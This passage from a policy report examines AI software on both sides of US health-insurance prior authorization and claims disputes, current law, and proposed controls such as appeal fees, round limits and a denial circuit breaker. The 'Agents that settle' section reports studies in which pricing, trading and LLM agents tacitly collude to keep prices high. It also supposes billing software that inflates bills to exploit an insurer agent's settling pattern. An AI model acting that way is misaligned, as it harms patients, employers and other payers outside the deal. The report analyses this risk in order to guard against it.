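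The effort required also puts people with fewer resources at a disadvantage. Gandhi and Shi found that patients of small providers were 55% more likely to be denied than patients with similar needs at large providers, mostly because small providers had less practice at producing the right documents. *BABA-Bench* cites evidence that people in households with incomes below $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial. Software that small practices could afford might narrow these gaps.

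The greater danger is that documents will become less informative. Medicare's denials worked because documentation differed between patients who needed more therapy and patients who didn't. If software drafts every note to match the plan's criteria, a reviewer will see the same persuasive wording in strong and weak cases. Cohen-Sasson's results show that polished writing can already mislead. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints flagged as AI-written, despite their extra citations, and 53.6% of the others. Inexperience may explain part of the gap, since first-time filers wrote more of the flagged complaints. Sun, Alpert and Jeon note in *From Gatekeeping to Audits* that automation on both sides raises questions about how effectively prior authorization screens requests. They are studying whether auditing providers could reduce the administrative burden.

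### Agents that settle

Automated opponents might also stop fighting. That would save money on disputes, but it could harm anyone who pays the bill without taking part in the negotiation.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which two sellers' pricing programs learned by trial and error. The programs were not told to cooperate and could not communicate, but they ended up charging well above the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This punishment made undercutting unprofitable. The effect weakened with more sellers but remained substantial with three or four. Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, though prices started to rise much earlier.

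Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found similar results in a simulated financial market. When prices were less efficient and there was little random trading, the programs learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. In noisier or more efficient markets, they became too cautious, because a program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck would drop that strategy and not learn that it was profitable on average. Profits stayed above the competitive level in both settings. The programs' identical settings helped them collude, although Dou and colleagues don't consider this strictly necessary.

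Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that there can be no collusion without agreement or intent. This dispute is partly about the definition of collusion. Calvano and colleagues use a common economic one, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments. By that definition, the punishing programs collude but the overcautious ones don't, although other investors lose money to both.

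Agents based on language models can reach high prices much faster. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues in which such agents reached high prices without communicating. Harmless-looking changes to the agents' instructions affected how high prices went. The paper also reports that pairing different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion.

An insurer and a hospital can both benefit at a third party's expense, even though they are not rival sellers. When an insurer runs a health plan for an employer that covers its workers' claims, the employer, not the insurer, pays for a generous settlement. An insurer that bears the cost itself can try to recover it through next year's premiums.

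Suppose the correct payment for a visit is $130 and the provider bills $180. If a dispute would cost each side $30, both gain by settling at $155. But if the provider's software learns that the insurer's agent always settles halfway between the correct payment and the bill, it can bill $230 and get $180. No disputes would be recorded, but prices would rise. Each claim takes days or weeks to get a response instead of milliseconds, but a large insurer and a large hospital system exchange enough claims for software to learn such a pattern.

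Language-model agents seem inclined to make deals. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how strong demand was, the seller didn't, and the two bargained over quantity and payment. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases, but took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. The weakest group of models accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

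How patient the agents were told to be had the largest effect on how they divided the gains, explaining 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced. Liang and Xu point out that a company can choose this setting regardless of how much it actually loses by waiting. In a medical dispute, much of that loss falls on the patient, so an insurer or hospital could set its agent to hold out for longer than the patient can.

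These experiments don't settle how agents would behave in insurance. Liang and Xu's agents knew the payoff formulas and could nearly always find a deal that benefited both sides. Prior authorization agents have to follow long procedures, and the pairs tested in *χ-Bench* mostly stalled. Filings and awards in federal arbitration were still rising in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the two sides quietly avoiding conflict. Secret concessions would be harder to detect than open conflict, though, because neither side would have a reason to complain.

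### Which failures transfer

| Failure | Could it recur in insurance disputes? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide crash within seconds | Very unlikely | No common price, and nobody can leave at once |
| Mass error by one side's software | Yes, and for longer than in trading | Michigan's false fraud findings |
| Flood of filings | Yes | Growth in arbitration and in self-represented court cases |
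| Spending that cancels out | Probably | Hospitals' incentive to match rivals' coding tools |
| Misread signals | Probably | Citation-heavy complaints that courts dismiss more often |
| Runaway growth in disputes | Possible | None that measures the loop gain |
| Tacit collusion | Possible | Simulations of pricing, trading and bargaining |

Among failures that involve both sides, a flood of filings has the strongest evidence, because two separate systems with good records have experienced one. Neither system records who used AI, so the evidence that filings can surge is much stronger than the evidence that software caused the surge. The incentives for a wasteful spending race are clear, and researchers have measured the same kind of race in trading, but nobody has shown how much of insurers' and providers' AI spending merely offsets the other side's.

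The nearest thing to a crash in insurance would be a backlog that forms when appeals arrive faster than an insurer can review them. It would take weeks or months to develop, so managers would have far more warning than traders did in 2010. But it would also delay care for patients whose doctors had never used AI or exaggerated a claim, because their appeals would wait in the same queue.

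## Rules that could limit escalation in claims and appeals

American law on AI in coverage decisions mostly regulates who makes a denial and how fast. It hardly limits how many denials an insurer issues or how many appeals a provider files, so it wouldn't prevent a backlog of appeals. Several other rules could limit these numbers, but a badly designed one would keep patients from treatment or give one side a new way to cheat.

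### The law in December 2026

The main federal rule, CMS-0057-F, applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on the federal insurance marketplace. Since January 2026, these insurers have had to give a specific reason for each prior authorization denial and publish yearly figures on their decisions (CMS, 2024). The rule also sets the seven-day and 72-hour deadlines, but marketplace plans are exempt from them. By 1 January 2027, insurers must also offer an API that connects their software directly to the provider's. Providers can use it to check whether a service needs approval and which documents to send, submit the request, and get the answer. The rule doesn't cover drugs, but CMS (2026) has proposed extending much of it to them, mostly from October 2027.

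TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) reports a November survey in which only one insurer in ten was completely prepared and 17% hadn't started. The rule doesn't require providers to build their side of the connection, and fewer than a tenth of them had finished it. Medicare does ask doctors and hospitals in its reporting programs whether they use the connection, but they can answer yes after using it for a single request.

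In June 2025, 58 insurers also pledged to require approval for fewer services and to have medical professionals review all clinical denials, according to CMS's *Electronic Prior Authorization*. CMS can't enforce the pledge, as Roll Call's *major insurers pledge to improve preauthorization* (2025) points out. The insurers' trade group, AHIP, says plans have since eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, a cut of 11%. But KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* found that AHIP wouldn't say which services were affected, and that the public dashboards federal officials had mentioned didn't exist a year later.

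The best-known promise, to answer 80% of complete electronic requests in real time, applies only to approvals (AJMC, 2026). An insurer could therefore keep it while taking as long as before to deny a request.

In April 2026 insurers also committed to a standard format for electronic requests. The commitment covers most medical services, including orthopedic surgery and scans, and starts in January 2027 (Thornton, 2026, *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*). Eight insurers that had signed the 2025 pledge didn't sign this one at first, though one later said it would.

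States have gone further than the federal government in regulating AI itself. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes several kinds of state law. Illinois allows only a clinical peer to deny care as medically unnecessary, and doesn't let an automated process make that decision alone. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI in these reviews to regulators, the public, providers and members. California requires periodic checks of a tool's accuracy, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect a tool at any time.

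These laws have two large gaps. Almost all of them cover decisions about medical need, so they may not apply when an insurer automatically lowers a billing code. They also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law exempts those plans from most state insurance rules. Most workers with coverage through a job are in such a plan.

Employers can partly fill the second gap through their own contracts. Amazon, Google, Meta and other companies agreed in October 2026 to reform prior authorization in their plans (LaPointe, 2026, *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*). In September, Connecticut issued rules for insurers' use of AI in its state employees' plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

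The state laws may not last. The Trump administration has asked Congress for national AI standards that would override "cumbersome" state laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The proposal would spare general laws against fraud and unfair practices, but KFF says it is unclear whether specific protections, such as the Illinois ban, would survive.

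### What a doctor's signature can do

A ban on AI as the sole decision-maker is easy to satisfy, because a doctor can make every decision and still spend very little time on each. In an eight-hour day, a doctor has 12 minutes per denial at 40 denials, 72 seconds at 400, and about seven seconds at 4,000. Cigna's doctors signed PxDx denials in batches without any AI. The Labor Department has used older rules against bulk denials by a large claims administrator, which settled and set up a fund for the people affected, but only after their claims had been denied.

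AI also changes what the doctor reads. Suppose the software reports that a physical therapy patient has no recent knee measurement because it failed to read the scanned letter that contains one. A doctor might find the letter by opening the record, but one who reads only the software's summary will repeat its error and confirm the denial in good faith.

Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that clinicians assess the rest without an AI summary or a recommended denial. They accept that this would save less time. They also warn that some tools learn from the outputs staff accept, so accepting outputs carelessly could make the tools worse.

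An attestation is hard to verify, but a regulator could test the reviewers directly. It could slip 100 old cases with known answers into the queue, each with a wrong recommendation, and count how many the doctors correct. The regulator would learn more about the quality of review from this test than from a rule about whose name is on the letter.

Proper review also limits volume, because it makes each denial expensive. At 12 minutes each, reviewing 4,000 denials a day would take 100 doctors, so an insurer would have little reason to deny small claims in bulk. But if the law sets no minimum effort and nobody tests the reviewers, a competitor that spends seven seconds per denial will have lower costs.

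### Published criteria and specific reasons

If the provider's software could read the insurer's criteria before sending a request, fewer requests would arrive incomplete. The share of requests that insurers return for missing information would show whether this works.

CMS-0057-F partly covers this, since the new connection must list the required documents. Participants in PHTI's workshop wanted insurers to publish their full medical policies in a form software can read, and to replace bare denials with structured next steps. CMS's 2026 proposal includes a standard that lets an insurer specify exactly which data it needs. The standard would apply to any insurer or provider that exchanges these requests electronically, which should include employers' plans.

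CMS expects the 2024 rule to cost insurers $182 million in the first year and up to $1.6 billion over ten years. In the November survey, 62% of insurers said it was costing more than they had expected. The expected cost is still small compared with the $3 billion to $4 billion a year that Medicare Advantage requests alone may cost both sides.

An insurer could comply with the CMS rule and still tell the provider very little about why it denied a request. Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* notes that CMS declined to define a "specific reason" and said the reason could include a reference to the relevant plan provisions. Citing the same clause in every denial letter might be enough to comply. Providers' software could also write notes to match clear criteria, unless the criteria require a dated test result or an image.

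### Fees that depend on who loses

Software reduces the effort of filing, and a filing fee can discourage some of the filings which that effort once deterred. The main choice is whether everyone who files pays the fee or only those who lose.

In the earlier model of 10,000 denials, software has cut the cost of an appeal to $5. The table adds two possible fees, both paid to the government.

| Fee | Appeals if 40% win | Appeals if 13% win |
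|---|---|---|
| None | 9,750 | 9,230 |
| $45 for every appeal | 7,500 | 2,310 |
| $52 if the appeal fails | 8,190 | 2,270 |

The two fees deter about the same number of weak appeals, but the loser-pays fee deters nearly 700 fewer strong ones. It can also apply to both sides. If the insurer paid $52 for each denial overturned on appeal, then denying a claim when an appeal was certain would save it money only if the claim was above about $110, up from $75.

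Patients should be exempt from appeal fees, because someone who is ill and short of money may not risk even a small fee on a good case. Providers could then file in patients' names to avoid paying, so the exemption would have to depend on who prepared the appeal. Insurers could avoid their own fee by sending queries instead of denials, or by conceding one session out of six and counting the dispute as a win.

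A loser-pays fee discourages filing only when the filer has a real chance of losing, and providers in federal arbitration rarely lose. Experience with charges on trading messages also showed that a flat fee can fall mainly on those who send many messages for good reasons. In medicine, that group would include specialists with unusually sick patients.

### A limit on rounds

A limit on the number of rounds would mainly reduce informal queries. If four answers in five lead to another query (*g* = 0.8), the earlier formula, 1/(1 − *g*), gives an average of five exchanges. A limit of two exchanges would lower the average to 1.8.

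A workable rule would let the insurer ask for more information only once, in a single list. The provider would answer once, and a clinician would then decide from the full record. The clinician's review has to start automatically, because the paired agents in *χ-Bench* never requested the peer-to-peer reviews they needed.

The limit would require the insurer's clinicians to decide some cases on incomplete records. Both sides could also get around it. An insurer could deny a request as incomplete, forcing the provider to start again, and a provider could resubmit a refused request under a related code. Counting exchanges per patient and condition, not per request, would catch most of this. The insurer could also ask for 50 documents in its one query unless the rule restricts that query to documents named in the insurer's published criteria.

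No federal rule seems to limit escalation in claims and appeals. The seven-day deadline somewhat restrains queries, but a denial for missing information meets the deadline and leads to a new request.

### Exempting reliable providers

Under gold carding, an insurer stops requiring prior authorization from providers whose requests it nearly always approves, which eliminates those requests instead of speeding them up. A 2021 Texas law requires state-regulated insurers to exempt a doctor from prior authorization for a particular service if they approved at least 90% of the doctor's requests for it over a review period.

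The weakness is that most doctors make few requests for any one service. The table shows how likely two doctors would be to reach 90% if each request had the same independent chance of approval.

| Requests in the period | Doctor with a 92% chance of approval | Doctor with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 33% |
| 20 | 79% | 21% |
| 100 | 82% | under 1% |

With only five requests, the outcome depends heavily on chance. Pooling requests across a whole practice or over several years would make the test fairer, but pooling across a practice could hide one doctor's careless requests.

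Software can help a provider qualify for the exemption by polishing its requests, and an exempt provider can then order more of the treatment without anyone checking. Exempt providers therefore need occasional audits. Insurers can also weaken the exemption by dropping prior authorization for everything they routinely approve, because the remaining requests are harder cases and fewer doctors will reach 90%. Patients who need the routine services would still benefit.

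A variant discussed at PHTI's workshop would let providers skip review if they accept a lower price. A 5% discount on a $500 service costs the provider $25, about what it spends on one submission. The offer would appeal most to providers whose requests insurers often refuse, so an insurer would probably want to limit it to providers with good records.

### Penalties for overturned denials

A penalty for denials that are overturned on appeal would influence an insurer's decision to deny a claim, but it is hard to choose which appeals to count. If the penalty depends on how often an insurer reverses its own denials, the easiest way to avoid it is to stop reversing them, so the rule would again favor insurers that refuse to change their decisions.

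Using outside reviewers' decisions avoids that problem. Analysts found that these reviewers overturned between 30% and 78% of the denials that reached them, according to the KFF Health News digest *AI Streamlines Prior Authorizations And Billing But Raises Costs*. But few cases get that far. Medicare's quality ratings for private plans have included the share of decisions that the independent reviewer upholds, and a plan can protect its score by reversing a denial just before the case goes to the reviewer. Only patients who appeal benefit from this.

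The financial penalty for overturned denials in Medicare's WISeR pilot also depends on people appealing.

A better measure would come from a random sample of all denials, including those nobody challenged. Outside doctors who checked 400 sampled denials could estimate an insurer's error rate to within about five percentage points, however many denials it had issued. Neither side could shift the result by filing more appeals or settling selected ones. CMS-0057-F requires insurers to publish figures on their own decisions but doesn't require such a sample. CMS has proposed adding the counts behind the published percentages.

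### Limits and logs outside the software

Rule 15c3-5, the trading rule that Knight broke, requires controls that block bad orders before they leave the firm. An insurer could similarly use a separate program to count outgoing denial letters and hold them once they pass a daily limit. A billing company could do the same for appeals. Such a control would limit mass errors, and it would need to measure only the number of decisions sent and the money involved.

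A stop on an insurer's review system should block denials and let approvals continue, because switching off the whole system would leave every patient waiting.

The insurer should log which versions of the software and criteria it used for each case, which documents the software read, what the software recommended, and how long a clinician had the record open. If the insurer later found a fault, it could list every patient affected and reopen their cases without waiting for appeals.

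The company pays for these controls and can defeat them by raising the limit whenever denials approach it. A regulator could require a named executive to approve each change to the limit. According to KFF, at least 25 states have issued guidance that lets regulators ask insurers for testing and audit records of their AI systems. This guidance is close to a logging rule, but it doesn't require a control that stops the system.

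### Pausing denials instead of decisions

A pause in approvals has the same effect on patients as a mass denial, whereas a trading halt leaves most investors owning what they owned before. An insurer that saves money during the pause also has no reason to end it quickly.

A breaker for prior authorization should have a different safe state. It should stop denials, so that a software fault leads to treatment. Innovaccer's plan for its unfinished software in Ohio followed the same principle.

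The following design is an illustration with invented thresholds. It covers one insurer and one service, such as physical therapy.

1. **Measure.** The insurer reports its weekly denials per 1,000 members. Partial approvals count as denials, and so do requests still open after seven days.
2. **Trigger.** If the rate is at least double that of the same period a year earlier, and there are at least 100 denials, outside doctors check a random 50 of them within five working days. They also check 50 every quarter, whether or not denials have risen.
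3. **Threshold.** If at least 15 of the 50 were wrong, the insurer must stop denying the service through its usual process.
4. **Interim approval.** The insurer approves new requests at once. For surgery and other treatment that could do serious harm, a doctor from outside the usual process decides from the full record within 72 hours instead.
5. **Repair.** The insurer rechecks all its denials since the rise began and contacts the patients it wrongly refused.
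6. **Restart.** The repaired process runs for a week without affecting patients. It goes back into use if outside doctors find no more than five errors in 50 proposed denials.

The yearly comparison catches slow growth that a comparison with recent weeks could miss. If the reference were the average of the previous 13 weeks, denials could grow by 5% a week and be nearly 13 times as high after a year, without ever reaching double the average. A trading pause with a moving reference price can miss a slow crash in the same way. The quarterly check is for errors that never cause a sudden rise. A test of growth alone might have missed a long-running process like PxDx.

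A sample of 50 is small, but it separates bad processes from tolerable ones fairly well.

| True share of denials that are wrong | Chance that the breaker stops denials |
|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 30% | 55% |
| 40% | 95% |

The restart test is stricter. A process that is still wrong 20% of the time has a 5% chance of passing, but one that is wrong 10% of the time has only a 62% chance of passing on the first attempt. Bad luck would force some insurers to keep approving requests for an extra week or two.

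Whether a pause is worth its cost depends on the error rate. If a treatment costs *V* and a share *e* of the denials are wrong, the insurer pays for (1 − *e*)/*e* treatments it could have refused for every one it should have covered. The extra cost per wrongful denial prevented is therefore

*V*(1 − *e*)/*e*

For a $600 course of treatment, that is $900 when 40% of denials are wrong and $5,400 when 10% are. Paying $900 to get a patient treated on time seems reasonable, but $5,400 is harder to justify, so the threshold shouldn't be much lower. The formula leaves out any harm from unnecessary treatment and assumes that patients don't request more during the pause.

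If an insurer approves every request while review is paused, patients or their providers might take advantage of it. Once providers notice, their software could send as many requests as possible before review restarts. The insurer could limit each practice's interim approvals to 120% of its usual number and have a doctor review the rest. This would protect a practice's existing patients but could delay care at a practice that has just grown.

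Providers would find it harder to set off the breaker. Appeals don't count toward it, so filing thousands of them wouldn't set it off. A provider could double the number of denials by sending hopeless requests, but the outside doctors would find those denials correct. The only harm would be the cost of the check, which that provider should pay.

An insurer could also cheat by splitting a faulty rule into ten smaller ones, which is why the count covers the whole service. Or it could approve care during the pause and refuse the bill afterwards, which the 2025 pledge doesn't prevent. KFF Health News describes a New York woman, Jocelyn Austin, whose insurer approved her admission to an addiction treatment center and then didn't pay a bill of more than $12,000. The insurer said the services didn't match what it had authorized and the records didn't support the bill. An interim approval would have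 to bind the insurer to pay, except for fraud or care the patient didn't receive.

The remaining loophole, and the hardest to close, is that an insurer could tighten its written criteria until almost every denial is correct under them. The outside doctors would also need to judge denials against accepted medical practice, and they would sometimes disagree with one another.

Even if everything worked, about two weeks would pass between the start of a surge and the pause. At 1,000 denials a week and a 40% error rate, about 800 patients would already have received an incorrect denial. The rechecking in step 5 is therefore as important as the pause.

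Disputes over payment are easier to pause because the patient has already had the treatment. A matching breaker could slow a billing company whose filings had doubled, if a random sample showed that many were ineligible. The company could keep filing at its old rate while a person checked the rest, and its legal deadlines would stop running. The insurer would have to make an interim payment, perhaps at its usual in-network price, so that it didn't profit from the delay. Providers complain that insurers profit from delay during arbitration's cooling-off period. Companies could avoid triggering the breaker by filing under many clients' names, so it would work only if identities were verified.

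### Controls that one side can't install

A hospital can limit its own appeals, but it can't see whether the insurer has counted the same exchange twice, or whether another hospital has received the same faulty denial. The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues, written for the Australian government, describes this as the point where an organization's unilateral reach ends. When several organizations' agents work under common rules, more of the controls have to come from shared agreements and infrastructure. Applied to insurance, that gives roughly this division:

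| Control | Who can install it |
|---|---|
| Limits, stop controls and logs for one company's software | That company |
| A limit on rounds | An insurer and a provider by contract, or a regulator |
| A common case number and message record | Both sides, using one standard |
| Verified identities for agents that file or deny | A standards body or regulator |
| Random checks of denials | A regulator or neutral reviewer |
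| A trigger based on everything one company files | Someone who can see all its filings |

Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill. A contract between one hospital and one insurer can't solve this problem, because a billing company may act for hundreds of practices against dozens of insurers. Reid and colleagues also warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene", as when a doctor has 4,000 denials to sign.

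Shared review tools could supply some of these controls. Mello and colleagues found a few vendors that sell to both insurers and providers and try to give them the same data and decision rules. If both sides used the same tool, they would at least agree on which documents had arrived and how many rounds had passed. Fewer requests should then need a second cycle, as in the Optum pilot.

If both sides used the same tool, neither would have an independent program to catch its mistakes. A provider may also distrust a tool from a company that owns an insurer, and employers may worry that the vendor will keep both of its customers happy by letting the tool approve generous bills. Random outside checks of approvals as well as denials would address both concerns.

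A less ambitious option would be a neutral hub that passes messages between the two sides without recommending a decision. It could count the messages, enforce a limit on rounds and flag a sudden doubling of one insurer's denials. Delaware has launched a single hub for electronic prior authorizations, according to TechTarget. Such a hub would give insurance something closer to an exchange, but it would need a different source of income. If the two sides paid by the message, the hub would earn more from longer disputes, so a flat yearly charge would be safer.
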